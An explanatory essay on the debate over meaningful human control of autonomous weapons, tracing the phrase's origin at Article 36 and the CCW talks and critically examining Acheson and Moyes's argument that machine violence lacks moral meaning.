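# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and the argument that autonomous violence has no moral meaning

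## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. Some warships already carry guns that fire at incoming missiles in this way. In 2013 the British disarmament group Article 36 proposed limiting such weapons by requiring "meaningful human control" over every attack, by which it meant control that is more than a formality. Many governments have since adopted the phrase or something close to it, but they disagree about what it requires.

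### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how it comes to fire. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, uses a description that it says many states share. According to its position paper (ICRC, 2026), a person activates the weapon, and its surroundings then trigger each strike. Sensors register an object, software compares the reading with a generalised *target profile* (the heat pattern of a tank, for example), and the weapon fires if the two match. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Some autonomous weapons do not use artificial intelligence, according to a November 2026 explainer from the Turkish news outlet Anews.

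The sensor-fused munition, which armies have held for years, is a simple case. As Article 36 (2014) described it, a gunner fires the round over an area a commander has chosen. Its sensors search that area for, say, the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that fits. After launch, the commander cannot control which object that is. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus also has a warm engine, and the group complained that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match the munitions' target profiles.

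Remotely piloted drones differ from autonomous weapons, although public debate often confuses the two. A British Reaper has nobody aboard, but its flight crew commands every weapon release, according to a 2012 UK government statement to parliament reprinted in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). A weapon that proposes targets and waits for approval is closer to being autonomous. A British military doctrine note of 2011 described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. That aircraft is not autonomous in the sense used here, because a person approves the strike. According to the note, letting it fire on the basis of its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". The airframe, sensors and recognition software could stay the same, so an inspector looking at the hardware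 might not be able to tell whether the weapon was autonomous.

States disagreed from the start about how wide the definition should be. When they first met on the subject, in May 2014, France wanted to exclude existing automated and remotely controlled systems, according to *Report on Activities* by Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch (2014). Article 36 wrote that year that nobody had yet deployed a "fully autonomous" weapon. The ICRC's broader description includes the sensor-fused round, so a drafter who adopts it has to allow for weapons that few people object to. The defence analyst Paul Scharre noted in 2014 that many uncontroversial weapons already in service would fail one proposed minimum standard of control. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, repeats the point in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014).

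### The law of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Its targeting rules apply to each *attack*, meaning an act of violence against the adversary in offence or defence. One attack may include several strikes.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy three tanks idling on a village street. The rule of distinction requires her to direct the attack at the tanks and never at the villagers or their homes. The rule of proportionality requires her to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires her to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as finding out who is in the street, choosing a smaller weapon, or calling off the strike when a bus pulls up. If refugees fill the village overnight, an attack that was proportionate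 in the evening may be excessive by morning, but the tanks would give off the same heat and a sensor-fused round would still fire on them.

Article 36 argued in 2013 that nobody can say at what point civilian harm becomes excessive relative to military advantage, and that the proportionality rule therefore calls for a moral judgement by a person who is free to get it wrong. The British doctrine note had treated the same difficulty as an engineering problem, hard for a machine but solvable with enough artificial intelligence.

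All three rules place duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty text on precautions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of the organisation Article 36, infers from this wording that the drafters expected people to use their judgement in each attack. The US Law of War Manual also places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, not on weapons, as Roff noted in *Magnifying human confusion* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, 2024).

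People who agree that the commander carries the duty can still disagree about whether she has discharged it by setting a target profile and pressing "launch". The US delegation told the 2014 meeting that weapons do not make decisions but match inputs against criteria that humans have set. On this view, the human has already decided by the time the weapon fires. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, objected at the same meeting to treating the weapon's release as the moment of decision, because the authority to decide has by then passed to the machine. The British doctrine note took the permissive view that an aircraft firing on its own sensors would be "entirely legal" if its controlling system could assess the principles of IHL appropriately.

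Article 36 conceded in 2013 that existing law does not explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons or require meaningful human control over each attack. The word "attack" can also be interpreted broadly. Roff and Moyes warned that if a weapon can strike scattered objects over a wide area and a long period, and lawyers come to call all of that one attack, then one human judgement at the start will satisfy the letter of the law. They therefore argued that a promise to comply with IHL is not enough on its own.

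### The convention and the organisations around it

States have debated autonomous weapons mostly in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's separate protocols restrict or prohibit weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners often cite the laser protocol because states agreed to it in 1995 as a pre-emptive ban. A rule on autonomous weapons could become another protocol.

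The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. Wareham points out that a single government could have stopped the November 2013 agreement to hold a first meeting on autonomous weapons. Any text the CCW adopts must therefore be acceptable to its least willing member, which favours wording that governments can interpret in different ways. After informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the work went to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which also adopts its reports by consensus and now has until 2028 to finish, according to Anews.

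Much of the public record of these talks comes from organisations that want new law. One of them, Article 36, is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. On 23 April 2013 it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. This coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation, reports on the meetings through its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, for which Ray Acheson wrote the editorials discussed here. The ICRC, which is not part of the coalition, similarly recommends a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that apply force against persons, with strict limits on all others.

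### How the phrase arose and what it assumes

Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots*, which it published on the day of the London launch. Others had already spoken of human control, including the US Department of Defense in a 2012 directive, but UNIDIR credits Article 36 with the full phrase. The group was responding to a pledge by a British defence minister, Lord Astor, who told the House of Lords in March 2013 that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Yet the doctrine note allowed for an aircraft that fires on its own sensors. Article 36 saw that a government could hold both positions, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so on a loose reading even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control. The group added "meaningful" to exclude that reading. It also called for control over "individual attacks", because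 commanders make legal judgements at the level of the attack.

The demand rests on two premises. Both appear in a memo to CCW delegates of November 2013, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), and Roff and Moyes gave them their standard form in 2016:

- People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The memo's example is a weapon that roams at will, killing people without reporting back to an operator. It doubted that any state would defend such a thing.
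- A human who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells her to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. In the memo's example a light comes on and the operator presses the button, knowing nothing else.

The first premise is a claim about people's opinions, and the evidence for it in 2013 was modest. The memo cited a survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 55% opposed autonomous weapons and nearly 40% did so strongly. The survey covered only one country, and majority opposition to a class of weapons doesn't show what the respondents thought was wrong with them. The button example is harder to dispute, since almost anyone will agree that the operator adds only a delay. But the button operator and the roaming killer are both extremes. Nearly every system that an army might want to buy falls between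 them, including the sensor-fused round and the drone that waits for a supervisor's approval, and neither premise is enough to determine which of these systems are acceptable.

Roff and Moyes wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to define the control they want. In 2024 Roff recalled that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. She also complained that many people had come to read it as a demand for physical control over the weapon, which even a soldier with a sling loses once he releases the stone. She takes control to mean the rules and procedures by which people govern the use of force.

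### Common ground in May 2014

The phrase quickly got states talking. The CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons, held from 13 to 16 May 2014, drew 87 states by the UN's count, a record for a meeting of its kind. Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom all said it was important to keep meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions. Only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called outright for a ban.

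In *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, the closing editorial of WILPF's reports on the meeting, Acheson called meaningful human control the meeting's "primary point of common ground". Wareham's report for the campaign uses almost the same sentence, so the two should not count as independent evidence. The French chair's report recorded only that many speakers thought the notion could be useful, while others thought it needed further study. Germany's ambassador, summing up the technical session, found a widespread understanding that humans should keep some sort of control, but no clear definition of what form that control should take.

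India's delegation found the concept of meaningful human control vague. The United States preferred "appropriate" levels of human judgement, and argued that Article 36's phrase did not cover the full range of human activity in developing, acquiring and using a weapon. Pakistan worried that the phrase would become a weak substitute for a ban, and thought it useful only if it led to a treaty prohibiting the weapons.

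### The drafter's questions, in order

Anyone drafting a treaty that requires human control must first decide what the control is for. If it is meant to protect civilians, a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would weaken the case for it, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin told the 2014 meeting that such machines might be possible. Greater accuracy would not weaken the case if the purpose is to ensure that somebody had reasons for killing a particular person. Acheson and Moyes argued along these lines in April 2015, when they called violence by a machine without such control meaningless.

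The purpose of human control affects what it has to cover. UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that speakers were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying what the control was over, as Article 36 had. The phrase could therefore mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions such as selecting and attacking targets, or over individual attacks. A rule about weapons applies mainly to the people who design and buy them, and a rule about attacks applies to commanders. A drafter has to choose what the control is over before saying how much is enough, for example how much the commander must know about the target area and whether she must be able to call off a strike after launch.

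Even a well-chosen standard may not be followed in practice. The log can look the same whether a supervisor weighs each target or presses the button whenever the light comes on, so the drafter needs some way to tell the two apart. The wording is the last thing to decide, because its effect depends on the drafter's earlier decisions. The GGE's 2026 draft text uses the phrase context-appropriate human judgement and control, as ThePrint reported in March, and those decisions determine whether this is a stronger or weaker requirement than Article 36's.

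## The argument that autonomous violence is meaningless

On 16 April, during the CCW's second meeting on autonomous weapons, Acheson and Moyes (2015) gave delegates a reason for human control that does not depend on how accurate machines become. In *The unbearable meaninglessness of autonomous violence*, they argued that when a person dies in an attack that nobody willed, no one can say why that person was the one killed, and that a society that permits such deaths treats people as objects. They concluded that states should prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

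### The occasion

Delegates had few reasons of this kind. By Wareham's count, 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate expressed interest in meaningful human control, but France found the concept too vague and India said its doubts had deepened. Switzerland said words like "meaningful" and "appropriate" have no meaning by themselves, so it advised the meeting to discuss control in relation to a clearly identified goal.

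Acheson and Moyes took their theme from Maya Brehm of the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. On the Tuesday, she had told a panel on the characteristics of autonomous weapons, "If we can no longer make sense of violence it is no longer meaningful." The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had announced her as a speaker from Article 36, Moyes's own organisation, so her remark isn't independent support for the argument.

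Jason Millar of Carleton University added that meaningful human control is meant to preserve something uniquely human that an autonomous weapon would lack. He also thought people might be able to exercise such control over some autonomous weapons. Acheson and Moyes report both remarks but do not pursue the second. They thought it more important that states use the concept to identify systems nobody should develop or use.

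### The argument step by step

Stripped of the week's news, the editorial's central argument runs as follows:

1. Violence is a form of communication, and it gets its meaning, as all communication does, from human social practices.
2. A machine that attacks without meaningful human control does not enact any person's will towards that specific act of violence.
3. If someone asks why the machine attacked these particular people, only two immediate answers are possible. One is "that is what the machine does in these circumstances", and the other is that there was some kind of failure. Both tell the questioner very little.
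4. Such violence is therefore meaningless.
5. A society that permits it accepts that machines may process people, or put them in harm's way, simply as objects.
6. That society dehumanises the people it exposes to harm, and it relinquishes or dissipates human responsibility for what happens to them.
7. Meaningful human control would prevent this, so states should prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

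Acheson and Moyes present much of this argument as rhetorical questions, and they never explain why it follows from their premises that the violence is meaningless. They also use "meaning" in several senses that a drafter needs to distinguish.

The editorial describes violence as communication in the sense that it has *expressive meaning*, which is what an act communicates to victims, witnesses and society. It credits this idea to unnamed anthropologists. An army that burns a village after an ambush is telling the neighbours what will happen if they shelter fighters, and the neighbours understand because they know that somebody chose to burn it. The argument is that if no human will lies behind a particular strike, nobody is communicating anything by it.

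The question "why these people?" concerns *explanatory meaning*, the explanation someone can give for why the attack hit them in particular. Suppose a sensor-fused round meant for tanks kills a farmer on his tractor. If an officer had watched the road and mistaken the tractor for a troop carrier, the farmer's family could learn that and call the officer careless. If the officer only chose the area, the family learns that a warm engine matched the target profile, which explains what the munition did but is not anyone's reason for killing him.

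The remarks about will and responsibility concern *moral significance*, which an act has when a responsible person did it for reasons and can answer for it. The editorial's two verbs suggest different ways of losing it. People relinquish responsibility when they leave a decision to the machine, and they dissipate it when a programmer, a procurement official and a commander each hold a small share and none of them answers for the death. An act might lack one sort of meaning but have another, as when an unexplained strike still terrifies a town. Several objections to the argument start from this possibility.

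The editorial's title overstates its argument. A strike may have no meaning that anyone gave it, but Acheson and Moyes think the decision to permit such strikes would be meaningful. It would show that we had found a new capacity to separate ourselves from people elsewhere, and were ready to let others suffer something we would never accept for ourselves. This last objection is about unequal treatment, so it would stand even if every strike came with a satisfying explanation.

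The argument also applies only to violence *without meaningful human control*. Israel's delegation told the same meeting that autonomous weapons would make no decisions by themselves but would "operate as designed and programmed by humans", as Wareham records. On that view there is human will behind every strike, but Acheson and Moyes ask for a will directed at the specific act. A commander who loads a target profile intends the weapon to hit vehicles that match it, but she has no intention about the particular tractor it hits. The editorial doesn't settle how specific her intention must be, so a drafter who relies on the argument has to decide.

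### Malfunction and easier wars

Acheson and Moyes also make two other arguments, but this one does not depend on them. One is about malfunction. According to Wareham, Darren Ansell of the University of Central Lancashire had warned the meeting about missing software requirements, incorrect code, inadequate testing and vulnerability to cyber attack. In their editorial, Acheson and Moyes ask what meaning anyone could derive from violence that results from such errors. There is probably none, but the same is true of a shell that falls short because of a bad fuse, and few people would ban artillery for that reason. Better engineering would also reduce the problem. Their argument about meaning also applies to machines that work properly, because they go on to ask what meaning the violence could have "even if the machine functioned as designed".

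The other argument is that autonomous weapons would make war easier to start. Elizabeth Quintana of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, cautioned that they might increase the capacity for military intervention, and the Palestinian delegation thought that removing people from the battlefield would reduce the chances of dialogue and peace. Human control over each attack might not do much to change how often states fight. A crew controls a remotely piloted drone, but the drone still lets a government fight without risking its own soldiers. Acheson (2016), in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, noted that armed drones had already expanded the battlefield. Someone worried mainly about war becoming easier to start would therefore have to restrict more than autonomy.

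### The case for relying on weapons reviews

On Wednesday afternoon's legal panel, William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services for the Royal Air Force, and Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, rejected calls for a prohibition. (The editorial incorrectly places Jensen at New York University; Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) gives the correct affiliation.) They held that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that states should rely on the weapons reviews that article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires. In such a review, a government determines whether the law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Boothby and Jensen acknowledged that autonomous weapons might have difficulty complying with the law, but thought that technology could in principle overcome this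 difficulty.

A member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who was openly hostile to both men, gave a fuller account of their reasoning in The New Atlantis (2015). Jensen recalled the 1899 moratorium on dropping bombs from balloons and the horror that submarines first provoked, apparently to show that attempts to stop new weapons do not last. He then described a weapon that could watch a crowd from every side, detect metal objects, raised pulses and quickened breathing, identify the gunman within milliseconds and take "appropriate action".

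An explanation of why Jensen's weapon shot a particular man could be very detailed, down to the metal he was carrying and his racing heart. The weapon might also make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. Acheson and Moyes would presumably still regard the explanation as a longer version of "that is what the machine does in these circumstances", because nobody considered the man and decided to shoot him. A weapons review would not address this objection, because reviewers compare a weapon with existing law, and no targeting rule concerns whether a death has meaning.

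The campaigners' legal reply was that humans must apply humanitarian law to each attack in its specific circumstances. According to Acheson and Moyes, most of the delegations that spoke seemed to agree. Article 36's statement to the panel, in *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), adds that machines do not make "legal judgements" and that computation is not equivalent to human deliberation. If the law does require a human judgement about every attack, a weapon that attacks without that judgement is unlawful however well it picks out gunmen, and a competent reviewer should reject it. Jensen has continued to dispute that requirement in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020).

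There were practical objections too. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC, the third speaker on the panel, encouraged all states to carry out reviews but thought that autonomous weapons raised too many issues to leave to individual governments, which might apply the law inconsistently. Article 36 complained that few states comply with the duty to review, that the process lacks transparency, and that reviewers have no agreed way to assess how much human control a weapon needs.

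Article 36 later accepted a role for weapons reviews. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposed that a new treaty should oblige states to ensure human control, and that national reviewers should then test weapons against that obligation. This concedes part of Boothby and Jensen's argument, since any rule on human control will require someone to inspect actual weapons. But reviewers can only apply the standard they are given, and the group still denied that existing law supplies the right one.

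### From "meaningless" to "prohibit"

A reader could agree that autonomous violence is meaningless and still not want a treaty against it. Acheson and Moyes appeal to the CCW, which affirms a need for the "codification and progressive development" of the law of armed conflict. That shows that the convention's members may make new law, but not that meaninglessness is a good enough reason to do so.

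Greece's delegation had raised this difficulty the day before. The editorial cites Greece's view that states should start from the ethical question of whether humans should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. In Wareham's fuller account, Greece also asked what legal basis a prohibition would have if the weapons could comply fully with IHL, and how anyone could turn the ethical concern into a legal provision. Greece could think only of the Martens Clause, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where treaties are silent, and doubted that such a general principle was enough.

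The editorial's best answer is that autonomous violence dehumanises its victims. Calling an act "meaningless" means that it lacks something, but dehumanising people wrongs them, and preventing wrongs to the victims of war is a familiar purpose of humanitarian law. The case for prohibition therefore rests heavily on the inference from "nobody willed this strike" to "we are treating these people as objects". This inference is close to the argument from human dignity, which the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns made at the same meeting.

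A ban on the weapons themselves also assumes that nobody could use them under meaningful human control. According to The New Atlantis, Boothby told the panel that autonomous weapons were incompatible with such control, and he dismissed the concept of meaningful human control for that reason. Millar thought the two were sometimes compatible.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. In its statement of 13 April, Article 36 defines fully autonomous weapons as those that do not allow meaningful human control. By that definition nobody could use one under control, so the ban follows easily, but it is no longer clear which weapons it covers. The sensor-fused round is a good test because a commander might fire it at a column in empty desert that she has watched all morning, or over a village that she has never seen. The argument from meaning is much stronger in the village, although the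 round is the same. The group allowed for this when it said that the requirement was likely to prohibit certain weapons "or certain uses of weapons".

In doubtful cases, Article 36 put the burden of proof on the weapon's supporters, saying they should not develop or use it unless they can demonstrate meaningful human control over it. The group also wanted a rule before governments had the weapons because, in its experience, governments that possess a weapon tend to argue that it must be legal because nobody has prohibited it.

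A ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement for meaningful human control can have different results, although Wareham treats them as negative and positive statements of one rule. In the system described earlier, the operator presses a button whenever a light comes on. A requirement for meaningful control over each attack would forbid this system, but a ban on autonomous weapons might not, because a person approves each strike. The argument from meaning applies to it almost as strongly as to a fully autonomous system, because the operator has no idea why the people targeted should die. A drafter who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to include the requirement for control.

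### Human meaning in the phrase itself

When Article 36 first demanded "meaningful" control in 2013, it used the word simply to exclude control that existed only on a loose reading. By April 2015 its speakers were telling delegates that no state had defended human control "devoid of meaning". That phrase could describe insubstantial control or control that carries no human meaning. The editorial, published the same week, draws on the second sense.

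Moyes made the link explicit a year later. *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36's background paper for the April 2016 meeting, gives his reasons for preferring the word "meaningful". The term is broad, and it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context. It derives from an overarching principle, whereas "effective" and "sufficient" are about outcomes. It also "implies human meaning rather than something administrative, technical or bureaucratic".

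This last reason is close to the editorial's argument. An operator who confirms that the software has completed its checks exercises administrative control. Moyes wanted a person to understand the attack and intend it, but he gave the point a single clause and then said that arguments over the adjective should not delay defining control. Most of the paper is about the danger of stretching the word "attack", which could make human legal judgement "meaningless".

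Later statements give the word even less importance. Article 36 wrote in 2017 that "meaningful" arguably brings in concerns about dignity, while "sufficient" implies a minimal requirement, but it called the whole phrase a placeholder. At the CCW talks in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group said that either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" would serve as an "overarching shorthand" for the human element. A drafter should not assume that putting the word "meaningful" in a treaty also puts the moral argument there, since many of the governments that use the word have probably never connected the two.

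### Dehumanisation and the targeting of people

Acheson developed the moral side of the argument in the CCW Report of 13 April 2016, writing that what we use to kill each other, and how we do it, "has meaning in itself". This is compatible with the earlier editorial on the meaninglessness of autonomous violence, because the editorial was about the single strike and this claim is about the choice of weapon. That choice reflects and changes relations between the people who make it and the people who live with the results.

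Acheson was most concerned about relations of inequality. Rich, technologically advanced countries may want autonomous weapons to protect their soldiers' lives, which would push the risk onto the rest of the world. The people targeted might be unable to detect an attack, defend themselves or fight back by equivalent means. The 2015 editorial had touched on this in a reference to doing to others what we would not accept for ourselves. The later piece describes "weapons of power, dominance, inequality, and othering".

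Acheson also wrote that turning men and women into fighters has tended to require breaking down their ethics and building up a violent masculinity that lacks empathy. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would complete this process, because an algorithm has no conscience or emotion that might hold it back. This observation both supports and complicates the argument from meaning. If training already teaches soldiers to see their targets as less than human, then a soldier in control of a weapon could still see the target as a person, but there is no guarantee of it.

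By 2017 Article 36 had condensed the moral argument into a warning that without the capacity for human control "there may be a moral deficit in the use of force". The concern about treating people as objects is easier to recognise in the Stop Killer Robots coalition's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a weapon needs a target profile for human beings and fires when a shape, heat pattern or pulse rate matches it, so it quite literally processes people as objects.

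The 2015 argument covers more than weapons that target people, because Acheson and Moyes also objected to putting people in harm's way as objects. The farmer on his tractor was killed by a munition meant for tanks, so a ban limited to weapons that target people would not have protected him. But the argument gives little reason to restrict a warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea, where it is unlikely to hit anyone.

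## Objections to the argument from meaning

Acheson and Moyes never settle whether autonomous violence is meaningless because it communicates nothing (expressive meaning), because nobody can explain it (explanatory meaning), or because nobody is accountable for it (moral significance). Most objections to their argument apply to one of these senses but not to another, so a drafter has to consider each sense separately to judge how much of the argument holds.

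### What each step needs

A killing can have little or no expressive meaning and still have an explanation and moral significance. *Beyond the utility of violence*, an article based on fieldwork in a village in the South African lowveld, traces most of the homicides there to men who struck out in anger. They were not sending anyone a message or pursuing an advantage, and they did not foresee that somebody would die. Yet the neighbours could presumably say what each quarrel was about, and a court could judge the man who struck the blow.

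Most of the editorial's steps concern only one sense of "meaning", but the premise that no human willed the specific strike is harder to assign to one sense. It bears most directly on moral significance, because if nobody willed the strike, nobody can have carried it out for reasons. It supports a conclusion about communication only if sending a message requires willing the particular act that conveys it, and a conclusion about explanation only if an explanation must cite somebody's reasons.

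When Acheson and Moyes conclude that autonomous violence is meaningless, they could therefore mean any of three things, none of which justifies a prohibition by itself. An argument for prohibition also needs the premise that violence without that sort of meaning is wrong, or at least worse than the violence it would replace.

### Strikes that send a message

Acheson and Moyes appear to contradict themselves. They hold that machine violence has no meaning, but also that it would "represent a social acceptance" that machines can process human beings as objects. If the violence represents an attitude towards its victims, it surely has some meaning.

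Defenders of the argument can answer that the attitude lies in the decision to permit such strikes, not in any single strike. This removes the contradiction, but a single strike probably still communicates something. A speed camera can trigger a fine without any official choosing to issue it, and the driver still understands that the authorities disapprove of speeding. Similarly, a commander who keeps armed machines over a valley for a month tells its inhabitants to stay off the roads. Each death on the road conveys that warning again, even if she never hears about it. Choosing the policy seems to be enough for her to communicate through the strikes it permits.

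The claim about permission is more promising, but it is a complaint about what the violence expresses, so it can't also show that the violence is meaningless. The claim depends on how people interpret the decision. A government that bought autonomous weapons because they hit fewer bystanders would say it was showing concern for life. Acheson and Moyes would need a reason to think their interpretation is the right one.

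### What anthropologists dispute

One of the editorial's unnamed anthropologists may be David Riches. In *Violence*, Strathern and Stewart summarise his 1986 model as a triangle of performer, victim and witness. Each may judge the act differently, and Riches thought violence "inherently liable to be contested on the question of legitimacy". He also thought violence makes a good social resource because people rarely mistake it for anything else, can see it plainly, and often need only their bodies to perform it.

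Riches later defined violence as "contestably rendering physical hurt". Abbink (2000), in *Restoring the balance*, calls this a communicative definition and takes it to imply that even crude and apparently aimless violence always communicates something, such as protest, intimidation or self-assertion.

This helps Acheson and Moyes less than it seems to. If all violence communicates, then a machine's strike communicates too, unless it is not violence in Riches's sense. Abbink's gloss leaves room for this, since he takes the definition to cover intentional harm between people who know that they disagree about its legitimacy. But the performer alone does not decide what an act means. Strathern and Stewart point out that people may not agree at all on the meaning of a violent act, and they are willing to look for its performers at some distance from it. In parts of Papua New Guinea, when someone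 dies by suicide after harsh public shaming, the relatives may blame the people who did the shaming and demand compensation in pigs, shells or money. Relatives who reason this way could also trace a machine's strike back to the commander who sent it.

Anton Blok, the Dutch anthropologist who wrote *The enigma of senseless violence* (2001), is wary of calling violence "meaningless". In *Zinloos en zinvol geweld* ("senseless and meaningful violence"), he argues that Western commentators make violence look senseless by taking each case out of context. In his view, studying it alongside a society's codes, symbols and history shows that it is a symbolic activity. A follower of Blok would suspect Acheson and Moyes of the same mistake, since they consider one strike in isolation and then find no meaning in it.

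The best reply from defenders of the argument is that the context does not fully explain why a machine hit a particular target. A historian could learn why the army was in the valley, why it bought the machines and what the commander hoped to achieve with them. But the historian would find no reason why a machine hit one lorry and not the one behind it, except that its sensors registered that lorry first.

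In *Dead zones of the imagination*, Graeber (2012) thinks that anthropologists of violence are wrong to emphasise its meaning, as Neil Whitehead does when he compares violence to poetry. He grants that their basic point isn't untrue, but he is more interested in how force lets people make arbitrary decisions and skip the debate and clarification that more equal relations require. People who can rely on fear do not have to do the "interpretative labor" of understanding anyone else.

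Graeber's example comes from his fieldwork in rural Madagascar. An official who wanted to go home early told him in French that the office was closed. Graeber replied in Malagasy, pretending not to know French, but the official, who had often chatted with him in Malagasy, kept repeating the French sentence. Others confirmed Graeber's suspicion that if the official had spoken Malagasy, he would have had to explain why the office was closing. French was the language of command, which people used when they didn't have to give reasons.

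If force can work without mutual understanding, then communication isn't what makes it distinctive, and the editorial's first premise matters much less. But Graeber also gives Acheson and Moyes a better way to state their worry. A soldier who aims at someone has to interpret that person at least a little, if only to decide whether he is carrying a rifle or a rake. Someone who sends out an autonomous weapon need not do even that. The Madagascar case also differs because the official had a reason for closing the office and withheld it, whereas a commander whose machine has killed a stranger may have had no reason for killing that person.

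Thornton (1995), in *The Peculiar Temporality of Violence*, departs further from the editorial's premise. He holds that violence simply "happens" and that observers assign it significance. On his view, a machine's strike would be no more meaningless than a rifle shot, because observers supply the meaning of both. Because experts are this divided, the argument is stronger without the premise that violence is communication, and most of what Acheson and Moyes care about does not depend on it.

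### Killing that is full of meaning

Meaning can make violence worse. A man who kills his neighbour because of the neighbour's religion sends a clear message, can say exactly why he chose this victim, and is fully responsible for what he did. The killing has meaning in all of these senses. If meaning improved violence, a hate crime like this would be preferable to a fatal accident.

Shared meanings can also make killing easier. Abbink describes the Chai, cattle herders of southern Ethiopia, whose men compose songs about their deeds in raids and war and revise them throughout their lives. The Chai say that boys must learn to overcome a natural inhibition against shedding blood. But their customs also restrain violence. Young men duel under referees with poles more than two metres long, and the rules forbid killing an opponent. If someone dies anyway, his family and the killer's should negotiate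 compensation. Abbink thinks that outside pressures, including an influx of automatic rifles, have partly disturbed this ritual control. His account suggests that shared meanings can both license and limit violence, depending on what they are.

Acheson and Moyes could reply that meaning is necessary for tolerable killing but not sufficient. The man who murdered his neighbour acted for reasons, so others can argue with him, condemn him and punish him. The reply is fair, but it relies entirely on moral significance, since the murderer's message and his explanation only add to the charge against him. It also does not settle whether a killing with nobody to condemn is worse than one by somebody full of hatred.

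Supporters of autonomous weapons see the machines' lack of emotion as an advantage. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin's claim that engineers can design unmanned systems without emotions that cloud judgement. They accept that rage and fear cause atrocities, but argue that dispassion has caused them too. The philosopher Jonathan Glover wrote that "cold violence" should disturb us far more than "the beast of rage in man", and Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons are more likely to accelerate cold violence than to prevent it.

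### Impersonal killing by people

Renic and Schwarz's history is a difficulty for the editorial because all the cold violence it describes was carried out by people. During the Second Boer War, the British swept the country in systematic drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In the Nazi camps, the colour of a triangle sewn to each prisoner's uniform showed the category the system had assigned them. In Vietnam, the US defense secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, tried to run the war by numbers, chiefly the body count. American troops came to see anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a potential enemy.

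The conical hat worked much like a target profile. Although a human being had pulled the trigger, an honest answer to why a particular farmer died would often have been "that is what we do to people dressed like that". This is hardly better than the answers Acheson and Moyes expect after a machine's attack.

Renic and Schwarz explain such killing using the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people's usual inhibitions against violence weaken. Authorization weakens them because the killer lets his superiors judge for him. Routinization gives him fewer occasions to ask moral questions and keeps his attention on the details of the task. Dehumanization leads him to treat moral principles as not applying to his victims, and it also damages him, because he stops acting on his own values.

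They find all three in the American drone programme, although a person authorised every strike. Officials first justified the programme as a response to confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but the standards slipped as the killing became routine. An intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and thought of him as "just a 'selector'". They think autonomous weapons would strengthen each process, because operators would defer to software that they barely understood, many people would each do a small part of the work, and the system would represent its victims only as patterns in data.

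Renic and Schwarz do not equate these weapons with colonial war or genocide. They also say the moral challenge is "not one of inhumanity", since humans will remain part of these systems. This conflicts with the editorial, which treats the absence of human will as the problem. If they are right, a government could keep a person involved at every stage and still kill in the way Acheson and Moyes condemn.

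A defender of human control might ask what is left to defend if human-run systems often fall below a decent standard. Renic and Schwarz accept that they do, but answer that autonomous weapons lack the capacity to meet it. War is full of ambiguous cases, which give a soldier the chance to notice that something is wrong and hold his fire. This is the best reply available, though it rests mainly on analogy, because none of their historical cases involves a weapon that selected its own targets. The closest is the drone programme, where the evidence is mixed. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge numerous accounts of operators who felt a disturbing intimacy with the people they watched, and say the dehumanisation occurred mainly at the level of policy.

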